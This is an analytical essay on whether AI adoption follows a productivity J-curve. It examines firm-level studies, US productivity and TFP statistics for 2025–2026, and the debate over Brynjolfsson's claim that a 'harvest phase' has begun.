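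Kikuchi dates a bank's adoption of AI to the earliest quarter of 2023 in which its regulatory filings contained one of a list of keywords. The list includes "generative AI" but also "digital transformation" and "robo-advisor". A keyword can appear long before a bank uses the technology, long after, or in a warning about risks. Companies also talk mainly about future gains, which were the subject of about 95% of discussions of AI and productivity on earnings calls, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis finding reported by CIO Dive.

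The timing of the losses is a more serious problem. Compared with similar banks, adopters' return on assets was about 0.1 percentage points lower in the quarter before they first mentioned AI and 0.3 points higher in the quarter they mentioned it. Return on equity also fell beforehand and improved afterwards. Kikuchi suggests that the banks were already paying for AI before they mentioned it. But the study's method assumes that returns at adopters and other banks would have followed the same trend without AI, and Kikuchi states that a valid design should show no difference before adoption. The results fail that test, so the lower returns before the first mention may have had nothing to do with AI.

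Profits would be a poor guide even with better dates, because spending on training reduces them immediately whether or not the training was worthwhile.

A sound test would need a reliable date of adoption, a comparison group with the same prior trend, and records of firms that later closed. To separate real losses from measurement error, it would also need data on training and redesign. Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, proposes measuring how exposed a firm's jobs were to generative AI before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which avoids relying on announcements. So far, Agyekum has tested this method only on simulated firms.

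### Generative AI

The manufacturing results may not apply to generative AI. The factories in the survey used AI before language models were widely available, often in machinery closely tied to the rest of the production line. A chatbot subscription requires much less installation. In a May 2026 survey of 734 executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that most firms' use of AI was shallow, mainly through subscriptions, and that the typical firm had added little capital. This suggests a smaller dip in productivity for now. AI agents that take over whole processes could require more reorganisation, which would make the losses at older factories more relevant.

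Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, compared firms before and after the release of ChatGPT. They used a language model to find statements on earnings calls that a company was actually using or investing in AI. The model's classifications matched human judgement in 87% of 500 test sentences. They counted a firm as an adopter only after two consecutive quarters with such statements. They then matched 1,296 adopters with non-adopters in the same sector that had similar size, growth and finances. In their main comparison, employment growth before adoption did not differ significantly between the two groups.

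Before late 2022, AI adoption reduced annual growth in revenue per employee by about 1.4 percentage points and had no significant effect on employment. From late 2022, it increased growth in revenue per employee by about 1.6 points, although this result was only marginally significant. It also slowed employment growth by 0.7 points. Rice and Guerrini interpret these results as a J-curve beginning to turn upwards.

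Their data also fit another explanation. The later period includes both firms that had adopted AI years before and firms that were adopting it for the first time. The improvement could mean that the early adopters had reached the harvest phase, or that generative AI is easier to introduce than earlier kinds and causes a smaller dip. Comparing the two groups within the later period would help distinguish these explanations. Revenue per employee also leaves out capital and purchased services, so it can rise without any increase in TFP.

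Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, found a similar change over time using a different method. They measured AI investment by the number of employees with AI skills, and found it was associated with productivity growth in recent years but not over the previous decade. Babina puts the gain at about one percentage point a year between 2018 and 2024 for a one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment, and says it built up gradually. The gains came from jobs that built organisation capital, such as systems for recording a company's own knowledge. This supports the role that the J-curve theory gives to intangible assets, although firms that hired more AI specialists may have differed in other ways.

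In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning ran an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. They gave a randomly chosen group information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These firms found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. They also sought 39.5% less outside investment, and their demand for labour did not change.

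The experiment tested the effect of information about using AI, not of access to AI. The largest revenue gains came from the most successful firms. The results suggest that knowing how to reorganise is a valuable asset, and that some firms can benefit from it without a long period of losses. But start-ups have few established routines to disrupt, so the experiment does not show that older firms could avoid the losses found in manufacturing.

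## Whether AI explains recent US productivity figures

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson first applied the J-curve to AI when US growth was slow. In the January 2020 revision, they asked how much hidden investment in AI would explain the slowdown. US GDP grew by 2.72% a year from 2000 to 2007 and by 2.17% a year from 2010 to 2017, a difference of 0.55 percentage points. GDP in 2017 was $19.5 trillion, and 0.55% of that is $107 billion. They took this as the investment that would have to go unrecorded each year to explain the slowdown. Companies' recorded investment in AI was between $26 billion and $39 billion in 2016, so they would have to make between $2.70 and $4.10 of hidden investment for each recorded dollar. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson called this "not implausible", since the 2002 study of computers had found a much higher ratio.

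The calculation does not work for the whole period. If firms divert $107 billion of output to hidden investment every year, measured GDP is 0.55% too low every year, but measured growth is too low only in the first year. To reduce measured growth by 0.55 percentage points a year for eight years, hidden investment would have to rise by another $107 billion each year. It would have reached about $860 billion in 2017, between 22 and 33 times recorded AI investment.

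Even for 2017 alone, the increase in hidden investment over 2016 matters, not the total. Recorded AI investment had quadrupled in three years, growing about 59% a year. If hidden investment grew at the same rate, it would have to total about $290 billion in 2017 to have risen by $107 billion from 2016. That is 7 to 11 times the recorded amount, which is high but within the range of the computer study.

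Brynjolfsson and colleagues described the effects of AI as "small but growing" and thought AI was unlikely to explain much of the productivity slowdown before 2017, when firms had invested far less in it.

### The claim that the harvest has begun

By February 2026, Brynjolfsson was using the J-curve to explain fast productivity growth. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) describes his *Financial Times* article. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its estimate of the jobs that US employers added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. Yet GDP appeared to be growing at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, up from an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He concluded that the US was moving from the investment phase into "a harvest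 phase".

The jobs revision contributed only a small part of that growth. The difference of 403,000 jobs is about 0.25% of US employment, so it adds roughly a quarter of a percentage point to growth in output per worker. Brynjolfsson cautioned that it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a trend. He also said that many businesses still used AI in minimal ways, while a small group of "power users" had automated whole processes.

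Other economists disagreed about the same data. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in figures for employment, productivity or inflation. He wrote that there might be a J-curve effect, but added, "Maybe not." Stephen Brown of Capital Economics pointed to the information and communication technology industries, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. Brown accepted that earlier job cuts probably reversed overhiring in the pandemic, but argued that cuts during a boom implied a large contribution from AI.

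### The official figures

Official estimates of labour productivity growth in 2025 were lower than Brynjolfsson's. CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* gives the first official estimate as 2.2%. As of August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports growth of 2.1% in 2025 and 3.0% in 2024. Growth therefore slowed in the year that Brynjolfsson identified as the start of the harvest. Weak output growth in the fourth quarter probably explains part of the gap between his estimate and the official one. Output in the nonfarm business sector, which the official productivity figure covers, grew at an annual rate of only 1.3% that quarter.

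Quarterly figures change a great deal as better data arrive.

| Period | Earlier estimate of labour productivity growth | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

These are annual rates, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year. The revision for the third quarter of 2025 supports Brynjolfsson's reading of the jobs data, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimate of hours worked and left output unchanged. The latest figure for the second quarter of 2026 comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026).

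US productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but by only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Comparisons with the same quarter a year earlier are steadier. On that basis, productivity grew 2.9% in the first quarter of 2026, which Fleming, in *Q1 2026*, described as a revival. Growth had slowed to 2.1% by the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

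Productivity has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5% a year of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but only matching the average since 1947.

TFP growth slowed from 1.6% in 2023 to 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. These figures matter more for the harvest claim than the labour productivity figures do, because a harvest should raise measured TFP growth.

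### How output per hour can rise without better technology

Output per hour rises with capital deepening. If a warehouse buys a second forklift of the same model, its staff can move more boxes an hour, but the technology has not improved.

Measured productivity also rises when the workforce becomes more skilled or experienced. If firms stop hiring trainees, the average worker is more productive even though no individual worker has improved. This could be relevant to AI because Brynjolfsson's own research found that AI was reducing employment mainly among young people in occupations exposed to it.

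The business cycle has a similar effect. Suppose a firm has work for 95 people but keeps 100 in case demand recovers. When it lets five go, output per worker rises by about 5%. This is a one-time gain, and part of it may disappear when the firm starts hiring again.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that in 2025 output rose by 2.6%, capital by 2.7%, and labour input, which includes changes in workers' skills, by 1.1%. Hours grew by 0.4%. Together, these figures imply that capital deepening contributed about 0.9 points of the 2.1% growth in output per hour, changes in the workforce about 0.4 points, and TFP the remaining 0.8.

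Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, found a similar pattern over a longer period. The contribution of capital deepening rose from 0.3 points a year in 2010–2019 to 0.9 points from 2023 to mid-2025. The contribution of labour quality rose from 0.2 to 0.4 points, while TFP growth improved only modestly. In the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, Li (2026) attributes 1.3 points of yearly labour productivity growth since early 2023 to capital investment and more intensive use of labour and equipment, nearly double their contribution from 2005 to 2022.

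AI could explain some of the capital deepening, since companies are spending heavily on data centres. But the national accounts already record data centres as investment, so this growth does not depend on unmeasured intangibles.

### The case against an AI boom

The economist Philip Luck's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, July 2026) attributes the recent productivity growth mainly to the labour market. Labour input grew 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than it had from 2013 to 2019, while output grew at about the same pace. Capital input also grew more slowly, which Luck finds hard to reconcile with large investment in labour-saving technology "unless intangible capital is being dramatically mismeasured".

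Capital deepening depends on capital per hour, so the fall in capital growth can be consistent with Sytsma's finding. If capital receives 40% of income, a 1.3-point slowdown in labour input raises the contribution of capital deepening by about 0.5 points, which is most of the increase Sytsma found, without requiring an investment boom.

These totals cannot show why firms needed fewer hours, because labour-saving technology and the dismissal of surplus staff would both have that effect. Luck therefore compared industries, using six measures of exposure to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None of the six predicted which industries slowed their growth in hours after 2022, or in which industries productivity accelerated up to 2024. A measure of how many surplus workers an industry had kept through 2021 did predict the slowdown in hours, even when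 Luck included the AI measures in the same regression.

This is good evidence that AI did not cause the pickup through 2024. It is much weaker evidence about the harvest that Brynjolfsson dates to 2025, because detailed industry figures end in 2024. The surplus-staff explanation also becomes less convincing the longer fast growth continues, since firms can lay off the same surplus workers only once.

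During the internet boom of 1995–2000, output growth rose to about 5% a year from its usual 3%. After the 2009 recession, by contrast, productivity rose because firms cut labour faster than output. Luck thinks the present is more like the period after 2009. He also rejects a comparison with the early years of the personal computer, from 1987 to 1995, because, he says, hours were rising then and are falling now. Official figures show that hours have been nearly flat, falling by 0.1% in 2024 and rising by 0.4% in 2025, so the contrast with the earlier period is weaker than he suggests.

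The most important figure in his case is the growth of the San Francisco Fed's utilisation-adjusted TFP, which removes the effect of changes in how hard firms work their staff and equipment. This measure grew by just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%. The San Francisco Fed reaches a similar view in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, which says the gains so far "reflect better tools for workers".

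The 0.07% figure covers only one year, and the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* notes that the quarterly series does not correct for imperfect competition or for the movement of resources between firms. The figure is still strong evidence against a harvest large enough to dominate the national figures, because returns on earlier intangible investment should have raised it. Luck concedes that mismeasured intangibles could reconcile the figure with a large effect of AI. That would be possible only if firms were still building intangibles so quickly that the uncounted output hid the returns on them, which would mean the US was not yet in the harvest phase.

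Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) give AI more credit, arguing in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* that its effects are already visible in US statistics. They estimate that making and using software accounted for half of the 2% yearly growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2024, and for half of the increase in that growth rate since 2012–2017. They start in 2017 because researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, that year. But their estimate covers all software, including payroll systems and websites that have little to do with AI.

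Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve Board conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity has been small and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. The national accounts cannot settle the disagreement directly because they have no separate entry for AI. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* uses an indirect method and finds that AI raises productivity, but the result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

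### What the error formula implies

Under the working formula, official figures overstate TFP growth only if unmeasured investment grows more slowly than the sum of capital growth and measured TFP growth. In 2025, capital grew by 2.7% and measured TFP by 0.8%, so the threshold was 3.5%.

Nobody has measured hidden investment in AI, but software investment offers a rough guide. Software investment grew by 11.1% a year between 2019 and 2024, faster than investment in any other type of asset, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics analysis that Indeed Hiring Lab cites. If hidden investment grew at that rate in 2025 and made up 5% of total output, true TFP growth was about 1.2% rather than the official 0.8%. Official figures would then still be understating growth, as they do in the first phase of the curve.

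The fuller formula allows a harvest while investment is growing quickly only if the intangible stock is already large. With the same numbers, the missing output lowers measured TFP growth by about 0.5 points. If the stock grew by 10% a year, the stock would have to earn more than 5.4% of measured output to outweigh that loss. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so AI-related intangibles are unlikely to earn that much.

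If Brynjolfsson is right that the US has entered the later phase of the J-curve, official figures now overstate the rate of technological progress, because part of the growth he cites is a return on earlier unmeasured investment.

### Whether the hypothesis can be refuted

Under the J-curve hypothesis, measured productivity growth is slow at first and fast later, so neither slow nor fast growth can refute it on its own. In December 2025, Sytsma interpreted US data as reflecting the early phase of AI's spread. Two months later, Brynjolfsson said the second phase of the J-curve had begun. Fed researchers quoted in Fortune (2026) warn that a long period of high growth is usually obvious only in hindsight.

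The error formula is a matter of accounting, so no growth figure could prove it wrong. But applying it to AI requires claims that could be false: that firms have made large unmeasured investments, that these investments are productive, and that their returns now exceed the output diverted to new investments. More detailed data could show whether the productivity figures reflect these investments or firms shedding surplus staff.

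| Observation | Firms are still investing | The harvest has begun | Firms are shedding surplus staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI training and process redesign | Growing quickly | Levelling off, or small relative to returns | No particular pattern |
| Utilisation-adjusted TFP growth | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Industries with the fastest measured productivity growth | Not the heaviest investors in AI | Those that invested in AI early | Those that kept the most surplus staff |
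| Output per hour when hiring recovers | No large fall | Continues to rise | Gives back part of the gain |

Only the second row has up-to-date national figures, and they are evidence against a harvest phase. Filling in the first row would require regular surveys of how much staff time goes into redesigning work. Executives' opinions are a poor substitute for these surveys. Baslandze and colleagues found that executives perceived larger gains from AI than their firms' results showed, which could reflect either unmeasured output or optimism.

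The J-curve account of AI would be much harder to defend if spending on training and redesign levelled off for several years and TFP growth did not improve. That would mean the unmeasured assets were worth less than they cost. An advocate could still reply that the gains need more time, so a fair test requires predicting how large they will be and when they will arrive. The Federal Reserve (2026) has proposed indicators to show whether AI's effects are spreading beyond investment into employment and productivity.

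### Arguments about the pace of AI

Commentators often use productivity figures to judge how important AI is. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) responds to a viral essay claiming that "something big" is happening. He says a San Francisco Fed figure of just 0.2% growth, adjusted for utilisation, hardly suggests anything big. He calls the figure labour productivity, but the Fed's adjusted series measures TFP.

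The J-curve is a reason not to draw that conclusion from the figure alone. Official statistics can show weak growth while firms are building valuable assets, and a capable technology can have little effect on national output when few firms use it intensively. Frey's main argument, that AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided, does not depend on the figure.

Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, draws the opposite conclusion, that the missing gains are delayed and will arrive when companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building with it. The J-curve does not support this prediction either. A firm that spends $1 million training staff for a system it later abandons has the same early accounts as one whose training later raises output. Both would report weak productivity growth at first, so weak growth cannot show that gains are on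 the way.

A forecast of large gains needs other evidence. Carollo and colleagues find only small effects so far, but they think large and lasting ones are likely because AI has many uses, is improving rapidly and shows signs of already speeding up research and development.

In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office added an allowance for AI to its productivity forecast. A lasting shift of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth changes the federal deficit by about $300 billion over ten years. CSIS estimates that the government would borrow about $2.2 trillion more over the decade if the part of the recent acceleration in productivity that came from slower growth in hours worked reversed completely.
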